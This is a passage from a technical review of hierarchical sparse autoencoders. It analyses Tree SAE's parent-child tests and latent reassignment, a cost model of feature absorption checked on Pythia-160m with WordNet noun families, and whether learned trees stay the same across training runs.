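Cao and colleagues use a similar gate in their Tree SAE, but training can change which parent a child belongs to, and the tree can have more than two levels. They also propose a second test for nested pairs because coverage can be misleading. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", perfectly covered another latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired very weakly on those political words, and even weak firing counted as coverage.

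Their reconstruction condition compares both latents with the true direction of the child concept, d*. The score is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

where all the directions have length one. It is high only if both latents point toward the concept. To estimate d*, Cao and colleagues train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent fires. The political latent scored much lower with the time latent than the genuine children did.

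The score depends on how we estimate d*. Suppose that, in our example, d* is the average direction of the child's inputs, (p + c)/√2. The separate directions p and c each have a similarity of 0.71 with d*, so the pair scores 0.71. If the child's direction is the merged one, the similarities are 0.71 for the parent and 1 for the child, and the pair again scores 0.71. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish a narrow child from a broad one. A probe could also leave out p altogether, because c alone separates the child's inputs from the parent's other inputs, and a true parent would then score zero. Cao and colleagues find that many sensible parents score well, so their probes evidently keep some of the parent's direction.

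The links in the tree depend partly on a rule for reassigning latents that have stopped firing. At intervals during training, the program adds up the loss on the inputs where each possible parent fires, then moves inactive children to the parents with the most loss per child. This reduces the share of unused latents, which reached 8% in one layer without the rule. But a parent can have a high total loss just because it fires often. A reassigned child then learns whatever helps to rebuild the inputs on which its new parent fires, so the program will produce a tree even if the vectors have no hierarchy.

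On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAE matched Matryoshka fairly closely on absorption and splitting. To test the parent-child links, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each autoencoder and checked whether the parent and child directions were both among the five closest to the probe. Tree SAE had more pairs that passed than any other design. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they divide up the parent's inputs instead of repeating each other.

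The comparison evaluates Tree SAE on the properties it was designed to produce, as the comparison with other neural topic models did for TraCo. Tree SAE's loss pushes parent and child features toward the same concept, and pairs that share a concept do better on the test, though some of Tree SAE's own pairs still failed it. Data generated from a known tree would allow a better test, because researchers could check whether each child had ended up under its true parent.

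### When the children disappear

Zhang uses "absorption" to mean that a shared parent direction replaces the child latents. In the cases Chanin and colleagues describe, the child latents instead survive, and the parent latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should.

Zhang's model gives child i the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent direction and rᵢ is the part specific to that child, perpendicular to v and to the other children's parts. If k children are present, their directions add up. The cost is the squared error plus λ for every active latent. One latent per child rebuilds the vector exactly and costs λk. A single parent latent misses the specific parts, so it costs α²k + λ. The parent alone is cheaper when λ exceeds

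α²k / (k − 1).

With α² = 0.25 and two children present, the boundary is 0.5. We can also calculate the cost of the dictionary we would want for a tree, with one latent for v and one for each rᵢ:

| Dictionary | Squared error | Active latents | Cost, λ = 0.1 | Cost, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child, each including the parent | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Parent only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
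| Parent and child-specific parts, separately | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The tree in the last row never has the lowest loss, because it always uses one more active latent than the first row for the same reconstruction. Adjusting the penalty λ only changes which part of the hierarchy we lose. When λ is small, each child's latent includes the parent, which has no latent of its own, and when λ is large, the children disappear.

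Zhang checked the boundary on artificial data in 30 settings, and the predictions were accurate to within about 5%. This check mainly confirms the algebra, because it compared the losses of the two strategies without training anything. Trained autoencoders switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, they kept a parent latent alongside some child-specific ones.

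Zhang ran a test on Pythia-160m using families of nouns from WordNet. The criterion for success, set in advance, was a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's predicted boundary and its absorption. The result was +0.41. Zhang attributes this to the measure, which depended on how many children a family had, and developed a new one using the same 50 families. The new measure compares how closely the dictionary matches the parent's direction and the children's directions. On families not used to design it, and with family size held constant, it gave correlations of −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

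Testing on new families makes the second result more convincing than reanalyzing the old ones would have. Still, with family size held constant, the predicted boundary depends mostly on α², which measures how much the children differ from each other. The correlation therefore shows that the dictionary reflects those differences, but it doesn't locate a boundary in a real model. The study took its tree from WordNet, so it didn't test whether the tree can be recovered from the dictionary.

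### Training the same tree twice

The main experiments on these hierarchical autoencoders compare different designs but don't measure whether the same design produces the same tree from a new random start. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features across runs or levels of sparsity. If the features change, the links between them can't be stable either.

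Tree SAE would be convenient for checking this, because it records a parent for every child. Researchers could train it twice, match the latents whose directions and activations agree, and count how often matched children have matched parents. The two-layer version has 6,144 possible parents for its 18,432 children. If the links were random, two runs would give a child the same parent about once in 6,000 cases, or somewhat more often if a few parents had most of the children. Even 5% agreement would therefore be well above chance, though the other 95% of the links would depend on the random start.
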